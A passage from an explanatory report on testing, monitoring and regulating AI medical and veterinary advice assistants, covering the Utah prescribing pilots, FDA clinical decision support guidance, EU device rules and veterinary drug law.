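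Agreement with physicians is a limited measure, because a physician who sees only what the AI collected may miss the same undisclosed pregnancy. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. In their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that the pilot should continue because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

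### What to watch after release

Test results apply to the assistant as it was when tested, so the developer should decide in advance which changes require a new test.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| A label or guideline changes | Remove the old version and rerun every question about that drug or disease |
| The model, its instructions or the search changes | Rerun the whole test, with some new questions, before users get the new version |
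| Users start asking about new subjects | Have experts mark a sample, and restrict the subject until they have |
| Someone reports serious harm | Stop unsupervised answers on that subject, find the cause, and retest before resuming |

A buyer can easily miss a change to the model because the supplier may be the one making it. The contract should require notice of each change and, if possible, the right to keep the old version until the tests are done. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep" in the Utah pilot, because a company may be able to change an approved tool substantially without the scrutiny the tool first received.

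Complaints are not enough to alert the developer to harm. In the earlier example, the assistant alone causes about two cases of harm a week. If users report one case in 20, the developer would get about one report every ten weeks and would have a 27% chance of getting none in the first three months. Many farmers would never connect a sick animal, or drug residues in milk, with a chatbot's answer.

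Someone therefore has to read a random sample of answers as well. If 1% of answers contain a severe error, a vet who reads 50 a week and recognises every such error has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within six weeks. If only 0.1% do, it would take more than a year to reach the same chance. It makes sense to add a second, targeted sample of answers about doses, emergencies and notifiable diseases.

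The developer also needs a rule for tightening the checks again. Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. In pilots like Nolla's, the AI's unsupervised prescribing is paused after such a report, and humans review every case again. A livestock service could do the same for a single drug or disease, which would be less disruptive than shutting down the whole assistant.

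### The rules for human health

In the United States, the rules depend heavily on who receives the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, explains when such software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, which come from a 2016 law:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
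2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

| Use | Position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| A doctor asks for treatment options for a stable patient | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis |
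| A doctor receives a single recommended antibiotic | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Software alerts a doctor to a possible stroke | A device, partly because there is too little time to check |
| A patient asks how much insulin to take | A device |

A language model can meet the fourth condition if it gives the professional enough information to review its advice, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March. The guidance recommends identifying sources, with dates or versions for guidelines, and pointing out missing patient information. This suits retrieval assistants, provided their citations support the advice. These recommendations help less with omissions, although the guidance warns that people may fail to act because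 software did not prompt them.

Advice software for patients counts as a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA's guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices, covering risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the discussion paper's two measures of risk are how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. These correspond roughly to c and h in the harm formula. The discussion paper does not yet change any rules.

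While the FDA has relaxed its position, states have become stricter. Lazarus reports that they passed more than a dozen laws on AI in healthcare in 2026, and that most require a person to approve an AI-assisted decision before it reaches a patient. A California law in force since January bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Utah's pilots suspend some state rules, but a state cannot waive federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its AI is a medical device that needed FDA review. The January exemption does not seem to cover it, because the AI analyses photographs of the face and its users are patients.

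The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no exemption for advice that a doctor can check. An outside body must generally assess software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment before it is sold, but a simple search of a medical library does not count as a device. The regulation therefore likely covers a retrieval assistant if its maker intends it to turn search results into advice for one patient. The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management and human oversight for such products. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so developers need to check the current text.

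### The rules for animal health

The US definition of a device covers disease "in man or other animals", as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out. However, the FDA does not require animal devices to be approved before sale. Its January guidance comes from the centres that regulate human products, and the guidance's list of 14 health occupations does not include vets. The EU regulation covers only devices for human beings. A company could therefore sell the same software for use on animals with far less outside checking than it would need for use on people.

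Veterinary law regulates people more than software. The UK's Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 reserves diagnosis, and advice based on it, for registered vets, with exceptions such as minor treatment by an animal's owner. The Act does not specify when a program's answer counts as a diagnosis. Under the American Veterinary Medical Association's policy on remote care, advice should remain general outside emergencies unless a vet has an established relationship with the client and animal. An assistant would meet that standard if it quoted a wormer's label, but not if it diagnosed a particular goat. The policy is for vets, so it does not bind software companies.

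The rules on medicines and residues are much stricter, and they differ between countries. In the United States, the vet who orders an off-label drug for a food animal must have examined the animal or made timely visits to the farm. EU law sets minimum waiting periods for off-label use. If a product's longest milk waiting period for any species is 48 hours, a vet who uses it off-label in goats must normally set at least 72 hours. An assistant that gave an American farmer the 72-hour minimum would be using a rule that doesn't apply in the United States.

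These duties fall on the vet and the farmer, who may be breaking the law if they follow bad advice from an assistant that nobody had to approve. Until regulators address this, a cooperative or clinic has to set its own conditions in its contract with the supplier. The most useful conditions are current drug labels for the country where the assistant is used, notice of model changes, access to conversation records, and a named vet with authority to switch the assistant off.
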